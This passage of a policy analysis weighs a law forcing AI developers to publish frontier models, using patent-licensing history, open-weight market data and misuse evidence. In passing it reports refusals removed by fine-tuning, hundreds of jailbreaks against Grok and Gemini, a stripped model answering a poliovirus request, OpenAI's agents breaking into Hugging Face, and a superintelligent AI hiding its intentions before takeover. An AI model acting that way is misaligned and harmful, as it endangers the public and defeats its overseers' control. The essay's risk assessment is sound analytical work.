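The reply doesn't work for governments, which could exempt their own projects. Public money for open research could also slow growth. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which, under some conditions, a donor who pays for open research slows growth by crowding out a disproportionate amount of private research. Someone who wants AI to slow down might not mind that, unless a military project replaced the private research.

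## What happened when governments forced companies to share technology?

Governments have often forced companies to share their inventions, so economists can check whether research shrank afterwards. The usual tool is a compulsory licence, which lets others use a patented invention without the owner's permission. Scherer and Watal (2014), in *Competition Policy and Intellectual Property*, report that American antitrust cases led to 107 compulsory licensing orders between 1941 and January 1959. The orders covered 40,000 to 50,000 patents, about 7.5% of those in force in any given year.

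Economists have studied a few episodes closely. In November 1918 Congress had the government confiscate all enemy-owned American patents, and from 1919 the Chemical Foundation licensed German chemical patents to American firms. In 1956 the Bell System, the telephone monopoly, settled an antitrust suit by agreeing to license its 7,820 existing patents for free. Xerox, which had about 95% of the American market for plain-paper copiers, settled an antitrust suit in 1975 by agreeing to license its copier patents cheaply.

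Celera, a private company, sequenced human genes at the same time as the publicly funded Human Genome Project. It held rights over the genes it sequenced first for up to two years, until the public project sequenced them again and anyone could use them. Although nobody forced Celera to share anything, its case is useful because it isolates the effect of a temporary monopoly on other people's research.

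### Who built on the shared inventions

Inventors have to cite the earlier patents they build on, so economists count citations to measure follow-on innovation. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 patents from other owners. The matched patents were from the same year and technical class as Bell's and had been cited equally often before the government sued Bell in 1949. Citations to the two groups stayed similar until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited Bell's patents 17% more than they would have without the settlement. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already had licences, so they gained nothing from the settlement, and they didn't cite Bell's patents any more than before. A general surge of interest in Bell's fields is therefore unlikely to explain the rise.

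Newcomers gained the most. Individual inventors and small, young companies cited Bell's patents 32% more, while everyone else cited them only 6% more. But almost none of the increase came in telecommunications, the industry the government had sued over. Competitors there could now use Bell's patents but still couldn't reach its customers, because Bell's operating companies bought their telephones from Bell's factories and refused to connect anyone else's.

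Xerox had no such hold on its customers, and its patents were the main barrier to rivals. Mamrak (2023), in *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation*, compared narrow technical classes in which Xerox held a large share of the patents with similar classes in which it held few. After the settlement, other firms filed about 160 more patent applications a year, a rise of about 1.4% in the technologies concerned. Established Japanese firms accounted for almost all of the increase, and the effect on American applicants was close to zero. The Japanese firms developed small, cheap desktop copiers, and companies such as Canon and Ricoh became serious competitors to Xerox in America.

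The German patents had a similar effect on American chemistry. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) compared 336 narrow fields in which American firms had licensed a German patent with almost 7,000 in which they hadn't. American patenting grew about 20% more in the licensed fields. The same test showed no effect among French inventors, who couldn't get these licences.

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) examined the opposite case, in which a company held exclusive rights. It found that Celera's rights to its genes reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%, compared with what would have happened if the genes had always been public. The loss continued after the two years of exclusive rights ended. An exclusive period in a release law could likewise hold back outside work on a model for some time after its publication.

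The size of the effect varies widely. Watzinger and colleagues cite a study that found a 50% rise in follow-on work after courts struck down patents, and a study of gene patents that found no change.

The effect of a publication mandate on AI would depend on what keeps rivals from the frontier. If it is secret weights and methods, publication would bring in new competitors, as forced sharing did with copiers, and many of them might be foreign. If it is the cost of chips, AI would be more like telephones. Most newcomers still could not train the next model, so they would build products on the published ones. The second outcome would be better for supporters of a mandate, because it would give the public more use of AI without adding many developers to the race.

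### What the owners did next

A release mandate can only slow AI if the owners respond by doing less. In these cases they mostly carried on.

Bell built on its own patents a little less, but the drop was less than a third as large as the increase among other companies. Its laboratories grew from 6,000 staff in 1950 to 12,000 in 1960. The settlement also barred Bell from every business except telecommunications, and Bell shifted its research toward that field.

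Mamrak compared Xerox with a weighted mix of Siemens, Bell and Westinghouse, whose patenting had tracked Xerox's until the government filed a complaint against Xerox in 1972. After 1975, Xerox filed about 16 fewer patents a year than this mix, and about 30 fewer than a second comparison group that left out Bell. Its research probably fell by less than its patenting, because a company has less reason to patent an invention that it must license to everyone.

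The German firms seem to have done more research. *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015) counts 1,246 licensed patents and tracks almost 80,000 chemical patents in Germany from 1900 to 1930. In fields where Americans had taken licences, German inventors' patent applications rose from about 11 a year before 1919 to 16 afterwards, while in other fields they barely changed. After allowing for patenting by foreigners, the paper estimates an increase of 28%, or 17% for patents valuable enough that their owners paid to renew them for five years.

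They think competition explains the increase, because it was largest in fields that had little competition before. But in azo dyes, where Americans licensed the most patents, German patenting fell from about 29 a year to 24. Dye makers had too much capacity after the war, so the licences may not have caused the drop.

The German result is the most encouraging for anyone who fears that forced sharing causes stagnation, because patents protect chemicals better than they protect most products. But the German firms lost only their American patents, so they could still profit from their inventions at home. The study also compares one field of chemistry with another, so it would not detect a loss of confidence that affected all of German chemistry equally.

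Bell had an unusual reason to keep spending, as regulators let it charge telephone customers enough to earn a set return on its investments, so it never depended on licence fees. The licensing was also Bell's own suggestion. The Attorney General had asked for concessions that would do it "no real injury", and in 1954 Bell offered to license its patents, which let it avoid a break-up. The share price of AT&T, Bell's parent company, jumped that March, around the time its managers met the Attorney General to discuss a settlement.

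Bell's settlement was typical. Scherer and Watal report that only 13 of the 107 orders came from fully litigated cases. Companies that negotiate their own penalty tend to give up what they will miss least, which is one reason to expect their research not to suffer. AI developers under a release mandate couldn't negotiate for a penalty they minded less.

The economist F. M. Scherer, who wrote *The economic effects of compulsory patent licensing* (1977), has suggested a broader reason. In *The Political Economy of Patent Policy Reform in the United States*, he notes research showing that patents did relatively little to motivate most large companies' research spending. If so, losing patents shouldn't have hurt these companies much, because they could still rely on trade secrets, a head start and established customers. Publishing a model in full would take away the secrets and, if the developer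 had only a short exclusive period, most of the head start too.

### Permission and know-how

Patents are public, so anyone could already read how Bell's inventions worked before the 1956 settlement, which added permission to use them. With a closed AI model, outsiders lack both the information and the permission.

The German case shows that permission to use a technology can be of little use by itself. American firms had most of their licences by 1922, but the biggest increase in their patent applications came around 1929. Moser and Voena attribute the delay to missing know-how. During a court case in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from a German patent and couldn't. Du Pont's first batches of blue indigo dye came out green. The German company BASF left critical information out of its patent application for the Haber-Bosch process, which makes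 ammonia, and American firms took nearly a decade to replicate the process.

The transistor spread much faster, because Bell taught people how to make it. In April 1952, while the antitrust suit was still pending, Bell invited more than 100 people from 40 companies to a nine-day course that included a visit to a transistor factory. Afterwards, 30 of the companies each paid $25,000 in advance for a licence. Watzinger and colleagues found that citations to the transistor patents started to climb in 1953 and ended up 52% higher than they would otherwise have been. Citations rose little further when the licences became free in 1956. The researchers warn against taking the 52% at face value, because such an exceptional invention might have spread quickly anyway. Still, the timing suggests that access and instruction mattered more than price.

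A full release would be closer to Bell's course than to the German patents, because it would include the training methods. Outsiders could probably build on a published model within months. This is a problem for supporters who want to slow the field, because the historical gains of around 20% came from weaker kinds of sharing.

Developers might dilute the effect by copying BASF, publishing training details that leave out the critical step.

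### Sharing that the owner expects

The largest difference between these cases and a release mandate is that these companies had already done the research when they learned they would have to share it. A developer that knows about a mandate in advance can decide not to do the research.

| Case | Did the owner know before doing the research? | How the owner could still earn money |
|---|---|---|
| German chemical patents | No | Sales outside America, and new American patents in the 1920s |
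| Bell | No, for almost all the patents | Regulated telephone charges, and royalties on later patents |
| Xerox | Only for patents issued between 1975 and 1981 | Its own copiers, and royalties of up to 1.5% of a licensee's revenue |
| Celera | It knew that a public project was sequencing the same genome | Sales while its rights lasted, for up to two years |
| Release mandate | Yes | Sales during any exclusive period, and hosting |

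Watzinger and colleagues explain the difference with a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Ufuk Akcigit, in which a government makes companies license all their patents, including future ones. This has two opposite effects on research. Companies that are behind catch up, and closer competition leads companies to spend more on research to get ahead. But leaders keep their position for less time, so becoming the leader is worth less. The Bell settlement shows only the first effect. It opened one company's patents in industries where that company sold nothing, and the newcomers could fully protect whatever they invented next.

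The case for a release mandate depends on how forced sharing affects the incentives of the companies that must share, which these studies hardly measure. Moser and Voena say that because German firms quickly returned to patenting in America, the harm to incentives seems limited, as long as compulsory licensing is a "one-shot response to an emergency situation".

The Xerox settlement comes closest to a test because it covered future patents for six years. Xerox's patenting fell only modestly, but the company could still charge royalties and knew when the obligation would end. Mamrak adds that American authorities had imposed more than 100 such orders since the 1940s, so one more probably didn't change what other companies expected. For three decades, large American companies did research knowing that the government might open their patents. That is mildly reassuring, but the orders fell on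 firms that the government had sued, so most companies could expect to avoid them. Under a mandate, every developer above the threshold would know that it had to publish.

Bell and Xerox also had far longer to profit from their inventions before sharing them than AI developers might. Bell's 7,820 patents were, on average, nine and a half years into their 17-year terms. The government opened Xerox's patents 16 years after the company launched its first successful office copier, the 914, in 1959. An AI model may command a premium for only a few months, and a mandate to publish it could eliminate that period entirely.

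The 914 is also the best historical match for the cost of developing a frontier model. Xerox spent more on developing it than the company earned in all of the 1950s, when many people doubted that the technology would sell. It's hard to imagine Xerox doing that if it had expected to hand over the design at launch. The evidence on what Xerox did after 1975 doesn't show whether it would have taken that risk, because by then it was a rich company improving a proven product.

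From 1966 to 1982, the Bell System spent 2% to 3% of its revenue on research and development. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least 36% of its revenue on research computing alone. A company can easily do without the income from research that takes 3% of its revenue, but a developer that spends a third of its revenue on research needs to sell the results.

### Would AI speed up or slow down?

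If AI followed the pattern of these cases, forced sharing would speed up the field, not cause the stagnation critics expect or the slowdown supporters expect. Xerox's annual patenting fell, but its rivals' rose by at least five times as much. Supporters may cite the Bell case to reassure people that research would survive, but it is also evidence that forced sharing makes a field move faster.

Supporters and opponents of a mandate who predict that it would slow development of the largest models have to argue that AI differs from the historical cases. They have good grounds, since each model is expensive and developers would know in advance that they had to publish it. Those reasons don't apply to cheaper work built on published models, such as new applications or smaller specialised versions. The historical cases are a better guide to that work, and they suggest it would grow, with many small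 companies doing it. A mandate could plausibly slow development of the largest models while speeding up nearly all other AI work.

The speed-up would probably also come before the loss of investment had much effect. If the law covered models that developers had already trained, it would begin with a one-off release like the Bell settlement, giving every developer its rivals' best models and methods at once. This should worry supporters who mainly fear the next few years.

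Lawmakers could avoid some of this by covering only models trained after the law took effect, but companies could then time their work around that date. Bell's free licences applied only to patents issued before 24 January 1956. From early 1955, when Bell evidently knew what was coming, its pending applications took longer than other companies' to become patents, and Watzinger and colleagues conclude that Bell was delaying them past the deadline. AI developers would instead have a reason to hurry at first, because the largest models they finished before the deadline would be exempt.

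## What have open-weight models done to investment so far?

Developers of closed AI models have competed with free ones for years, so the industry has already experienced a mild version of a release mandate's effects. If free models a few months behind the frontier discouraged investment, some sign of it should be visible by now. The best places to look are the releases of two Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026.

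### DeepSeek R1

R1 is a reasoning model, one that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known model of this kind, o1, a few months earlier. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an analysis from that January in which R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Investors began to doubt that AI would need as many chips as they had assumed, and on 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

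The companies that buy AI chips have kept investing. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, much of which goes into AI data centres. Its growth rates imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in all of 2024 and about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone.

Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity show no lasting break either. In October 2026 it estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The rate in 2023 was about sixfold, so most of the slowdown came before R1 was released. Epoch AI also estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are better at running them.

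R1 was a weak test of whether open models reduce investment, though. The investor Tunguz notes that the best open and closed models scored about the same for nearly a year after R1's release on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. But people who like a model's answers may not pay to use it for work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) surely exaggerate when they say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for anything economically valuable, but if R1 took few paying customers from OpenAI, it gave OpenAI little reason to build less.

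### Kimi K3

K3 was a harder test of whether open-weight models reduce investment. Cloutier and colleagues think that K3 and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do many of the programming tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

Moonshot said that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But it came very close on some rankings. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 ranked first on Arena's test of building web interfaces, and above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in general text while costing 40% less. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* reports that another evaluator, Vals AI, ranked K3 second overall, behind Fable 5.

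K3's hacking skills were much further behind. The British and American government testing institutes, in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 also lagged in mathematics, and suggests distillation as a possible reason for such uneven results.

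The Nasdaq index fell 1.4% the day after Kimi K3 launched, although MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* describes the model as adding to an existing selloff in technology shares. An analyst quoted in The Daily Upside's *Moonshot, Alibaba Train Spotlight on AI's Affordability* said estimates of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined value had fallen by $314 billion.

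Shares fell most sharply in Hong Kong, where Z.ai was down 21.9% by midday and MiniMax 13.8%. Both companies publish open-weight models, so K3 was a direct substitute for theirs. Under a mandate, every large developer would be in their position, offering a free model and losing its customers as soon as somebody published a better one.

Planned spending on data centres hardly changed between the end of July and October 2026. In January, the four big companies expected to spend at least $640 billion during the year. By the end of July they expected $720 billion to $745 billion, and by October $720 billion to $740 billion. Fitzgerald attributes the small cut to Microsoft, which blamed late deliveries from outside suppliers of capacity. In the third quarter, when K3 came out, the four spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

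*Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes how Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon reported strong demand for AI along with this spending. Bank of America expects the largest data-centre companies to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they could cover from their own cash, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% after its October results. If spending slows in 2027, a shortage of cash would be at least as likely a cause as open models.

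It is too early to say much about K3's effect, because companies plan data centres well over a year ahead and most 2026 spending follows from decisions they made before July. There is nearly two years of evidence on R1, but few businesses used that model for paid work. K3 is much stronger, and the evidence on it covers less than five months.

### How far behind the best open models are

To get its four-month estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap is the time since that date. This method favours open models, because one that scores slightly lower can still count as having caught up. If the open model had to score higher, the average gap would be six months.

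Epoch AI gives two other reasons why the true gap between open and closed models may be larger. Open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests, and closed developers don't always release their best models. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a gain that took OpenAI more than eight months.

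Most other measurements give a longer gap. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI, the American institute, judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the US frontier. UK AISI, its British counterpart, measured hacking skills, as did Epoch AI in October. Epoch AI also tested how well models understand photographs of people assembling IKEA furniture.

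| What the testers measured | Open models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| General ability (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 |
| Hacking (UK AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | Best available, September 2026 | About 7 |

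The gap has widened slightly in general ability and narrowed in hacking. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for general ability, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. In hacking, UK AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models.

Closed developers replace their models so often that open models have rarely caught up with the ones on sale. In jessicata's algebra, free models reduce a company's gain from an upgrade only when they overtake the model the company already sells, so open models that trail by four to eight months give a company that keeps upgrading little reason to stop.

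### Who uses open models, and who gets paid

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, found in its 2026 report on open-source AI that open models account for roughly a third of AI use but only 4% of the revenue. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report*, the usage figure is a share of tokens, and the report draws on data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models, so the figure is less broad than it sounds.

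The two figures may also come from different periods. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same Mozilla report for open models' 20% share of tokens and 4% share of revenue. Nagle's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025) gives matching figures for OpenRouter, where closed models have about 80% of use and 96% of revenue. It also reports that closed models cost six times as much on average, and a fifth of the tokens at a sixth of the price comes to about 4% of the revenue.

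Open models have since grown a lot on OpenRouter, reaching 69% of tokens in mid-2026 according to Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. If closed models still cost six times as much, open models would earn about 27% of revenue there. The actual share could be quite different, because *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that closed models attract the high-value tasks and open models the cheap, high-volume ones. OpenRouter also handles only about 1% of global spending on model APIs, and its customers can change models more easily than most.

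Open models had taken very little money from closed ones by the time Nagle wrote. Nagle estimates that without open models, customers would have spent between $350 million and $1.23 billion more a year on running AI models, roughly 1% to 3.5% of the total. The estimate understates the pressure on closed developers because it leaves out any discounts they offer to compete with free alternatives. Even so, a loss of that size wouldn't lead them to cancel a training run.

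Nagle found that software developers often stay with a closed model even when an open one is better and cheaper. Some have built their work around the closed model, some trust its brand or want its seller's contractual assurances, and others don't know about the alternative. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief, Krikorian, puts more emphasis on the software around the model, which controls what an AI application can access and remember. Krikorian argues that closed developers make this software expensive to leave.

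Such habits would probably protect developers less under a mandate. The customers Nagle studied were choosing between different models, whereas a mandate would let them switch to a cheaper host of the same model without rebuilding anything around it.

### What rising investment does and doesn't refute

Closed developers still had a lead to sell after R1 and K3 came out, which gives supporters of a mandate a good answer to critics who might cite those releases as proof that free models don't slow anyone down. OpenAI did not have to publish o1 when R1 appeared, and Anthropic did not have to publish Fable 5 when K3 appeared. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the quarter of K3's release, mostly by selling models that were a few months better than the free ones. A mandate would shorten or eliminate that lead.

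Capital spending is also a poor measure of the argument's prediction, which concerns the return on building a larger model. Data centres earn money by running models that other people built, including free ones, so Amazon could spend more on chips because of K3. Under a mandate, total spending might keep rising for some time while spending on frontier training fell.

Without a legal duty to publish, strong competition from open models has not stopped the race. Free models have stayed within months of the frontier for almost two years, yet the largest companies are on course to spend nearly three times as much in 2026 as in 2024. Open releases may even have sped up some developers. Prothom Alo reports that Chinese companies are releasing new models faster as competition grows, and Alibaba previewed a rival to K3 within days of K3's launch.

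Dean Ball's claim that open models slow the frontier is harder to test, because even if spending had tripled, it could still be lower than it would have been without R1 and K3.

### Companies that stopped publishing their best models

Meta was once the main American company to publish strong models, which it called Llama. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026) calls its first fully closed model. Meta's stated reasons included other labs' unauthorised use of Llama's architecture. Elon Musk's xAI had already moved away from open weights.

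Brooks (2025) had predicted this in August 2025, in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*. OpenAI had just published GPT-OSS, its first open language model in five years, two days before it released the stronger GPT-5 as a closed product. Meta had delayed its largest Llama model and hinted that it might put future ones behind a paywall. Brooks concluded that the companies were settling on the same unspoken policy, "open source behind the frontier, closed source at the cutting edge".

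Both companies cited uncertainty about the risks of frontier models. Brooks thinks this uncertainty doesn't justify withholding a technology that may become essential, and warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies have to rent AI from a few firms and can't inspect or adapt it. Brooks wants governments to permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on good evidence of harm, with outside testing before release if necessary. Brooks doesn't propose requiring developers to publish their models.

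Safety may have been a sincere reason, but the timing also fits a commercial motive. On Epoch AI's index, the larger GPT-OSS model scored 9 points below GPT-5, so OpenAI gave away a model well short of the one it was selling. Meta stopped publishing at about the point where it had a model that customers couldn't match for free. Its Muse Spark scored about 3.5 points above Kimi K2.6, the open model Moonshot released the same month, and within 3 points of GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released in March.

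In Habibi's model, a stronger rival lowers the value of staying closed, which could explain why OpenAI returned to open models after R1. Meta's retreat from open models was only partial, since it published a new open-weight model on 10 August 2026 and promised more, according to an article reposted on Campfyre.

Supporters of a mandate can use this history as evidence that a lead is worth money and that companies won't give it up voluntarily. Past releases are also weak evidence of what happens when a leading company has to publish, because the leaders have kept their best models closed.

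Moonshot comes closest to an exception because it published its best model, K3, but it had unusual reasons. It was short of computing power, and Scientific American points out that publishing the weights lets K3 run and spread on other companies' hardware. Moonshot was also behind the leaders, so it gave up less than Anthropic would have.

Investors were willing to fund this strategy. A month before K3, Moonshot was seeking $2 billion at a valuation of about $30 billion. That is evidence against the strongest form of the objection to a mandate, that nobody will fund a developer that gives away its best models. But Moonshot's investors may expect it to stop publishing its models once they are good enough, as Meta did, and a mandate would prevent that.

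Investment in open-weight models may not last. Astral Codex Ten doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will be the first to struggle for funding, possibly before the end of 2026, and that the effect on their models will show three to nine months later.

### How to separate open releases from general growth

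Share prices alone are a poor guide, because too much else was happening. K3 came out during a selloff, days before Alibaba's preview and a month after the US government withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models over security concerns. A fall in estimates of Anthropic's value that month could be due to any of these events.

Comparing kinds of work would be more informative. According to NeuronFeed, K3 beat OpenAI's models at building web interfaces but trailed Fable 5 by a wide margin on professional tasks graded by experts. If open models reduce what closed developers earn, the prices and sales of closed models should have weakened more for interface work than for professional work after July 2026. Growth in the whole market would affect both. Watzinger and colleagues used the same approach when they compared Bell's patents with similar ones from other companies. The comparison would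 need sales figures by task, which the large developers don't publish.

Researchers would also need each developer's quarterly spending on training and experiments, separate from the cost of serving customers. They could then check whether companies that depend on selling access to models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, cut this spending more after a strong open release than Google, which also has advertising income. Larger cuts at those companies would suggest that the release contributed, though investors might have turned away from loss-making companies for other reasons.

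The closest comparison to a mandate would be between developers that publish their best models and similar developers that don't. Z.ai and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, so their accounts should show whether their research spending keeps up with that of closed competitors. If it falls behind over the next year because of lost sales, that would be the first direct sign that having to give a model away reduces what a developer will spend on the next one.

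## What would compulsory release do to misuse?

A mandate would give everyone, including criminals, terrorists and foreign intelligence services, free access to the strongest AI models. The debate over open weights has so far mostly concerned models several months behind the frontier, but a mandate would require developers to publish the frontier models too.

### Why publication is permanent

A company that sells access to a closed model runs it on computers it controls, so it can watch for misuse, ban customers, block dangerous answers and fix a weakness soon after somebody finds it. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for the copies other people run, and it can't get those copies back. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and somebody leaked them within about a week.

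Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that this often easily removes the refusals. Some open models rarely refuse even without further training. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 hacking and biology tasks with dangerous uses, and the model refused none. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

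Closed models have weak safeguards too. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of general-purpose ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But unlike the developer of a published model, xAI and Google can fix their models for every user at once.

### The case against publishing, and the added-risk reply

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, made an early case for keeping some models closed. They accepted that open publication had so far done more good than harm, and thought that existing models were arguably not yet at the most dangerous level. They were concerned about models that might soon help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

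Publishing the code of ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers would probably have found the flaws anyway, and a programmer can fix most of them quickly and send the fix to everyone. Seger and colleagues expected AI to be different, because flaws in a model take longer to understand and repair, and a person who wants to misuse a model won't install the repaired version. They recommended that developers assess the risks before publishing, release models in stages and give outside researchers controlled access, with governments stepping in when the stakes were high enough.

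Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that misuse should be judged by added risk, the harm open models make possible beyond what people can already do with closed models, web searches and older tools. A model adds very little risk by explaining something already on Wikipedia. To measure added risk, a researcher has to name the threat, describe the existing danger and defences, show what open models change, ask how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions. By this standard, six of the seven earlier studies they checked were incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' analysis of hacking.

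They then assessed two cases themselves. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI as well. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had already caused documented harm and some run on a phone.

They didn't conclude that publishing is safe. Their method leaves out dangers nobody has thought of, and it doesn't weigh risks against benefits. In their judgement on hacking, they also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers.

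### Hacking since then

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find software flaws automatically. By November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said attackers combine freely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers offer illicit access to AI models that developers run on their own servers.

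The warning therefore doesn't show how much open models add. Some of these attackers would presumably switch to resellers if the open models vanished. The NCSC also said that the attackers weren't exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. But attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, which casts doubt on the assumption behind the low 2024 estimate.

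Criminals' preferences may also have changed during the year. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models required more skill and computing power. Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. States use open models too. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have retrained them for intelligence work.

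### Biology

The best test of added risk is a laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the steps of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off, much as they would be in a published model.

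Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. AI did help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made people about 1.3 times as likely to finish the core tasks, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.35 times. At the top of that range, about 15% of novices would finish with AI, compared with 6.6% without it.

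This trial is a useful corrective to demonstrations in which a model answers a frightening question. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes an open model, stripped of its safeguards, that answered a researcher who said he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The trial suggests that a novice with such an answer is still a long way from making a virus. But it tested novices, not trained biologists, and its models were more than a year older than the ones developers would have to publish under a mandate today.

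### Waiting for a first disaster

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in August 2026 against campaigning to ban open weights now, though he expects a ban eventually. He thinks voters resent the burden of preparing for a disaster but will accept almost any restriction after a small one. He therefore thinks campaigners should save their effort for dangers where it would be too late to act after the first disaster. He includes a takeover by superintelligent AI among these, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready.

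He leaves out hacking because a few billion dollars of damage would make governments act long before the internet collapsed. He thinks governments would also act early against biological terrorism. Most such attacks kill nobody, and AI would make them twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, so the government would panic after the first small successful attack.

Alexander himself raises the best objection: attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there might be no attempt between the time AI makes attacks slightly deadlier and the time it makes them far deadlier. To illustrate with invented numbers, if deadliness doubles every three months, going from twice as deadly to a thousand times as deadly takes about nine doublings, or 27 months. If somebody makes a serious attempt every five years on average, the chance of a warning in that time is only about 36%.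 Alexander also expects AI to make attempts more common, and if it doubled their frequency, the chance would be about 59%.

A mandate would make it riskier to wait for a disaster before banning open release. Alexander is relaxed partly because closed models stay about six months ahead of open ones, which gives their developers time to see trouble coming. A ban after the first disaster couldn't retrieve models that were already public, and under a mandate those would be the best in the world, not the ones some months behind the frontier that voluntary release would have made public.

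MacCarthy argues that banning published weights would have some effect, because a ban would reach the sites that host them and the cloud companies that run them, leaving a black market that most people would avoid. The ban would deter casual users much more than criminal groups or foreign states.

### Whether open models help defenders

Open models also help people protect themselves. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A security team can run an open model without sending details of its weaknesses to another company, and a model that refuses no requests will examine an attacker's code.

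Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Seger and colleagues described the same problem in 2023, noting that repairs spread slowly. Releasing a model to attackers and defenders on the same day therefore favours the attackers, who can adapt faster.

AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed systems before attackers get something similar without safeguards. The gap has already narrowed to four to seven months. A mandate could preserve some of this time for hospitals and other defenders by allowing an exclusive period before release, but it would do most to reduce developers' reason to race if that period were close to zero.

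### What a mandate would add

By Kapoor and colleagues' standard, the added risk of a mandate is the difference between the best closed model and the best open one. That difference is large in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models scored 76.2% on average, while K3 scored 32.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 did so in none.

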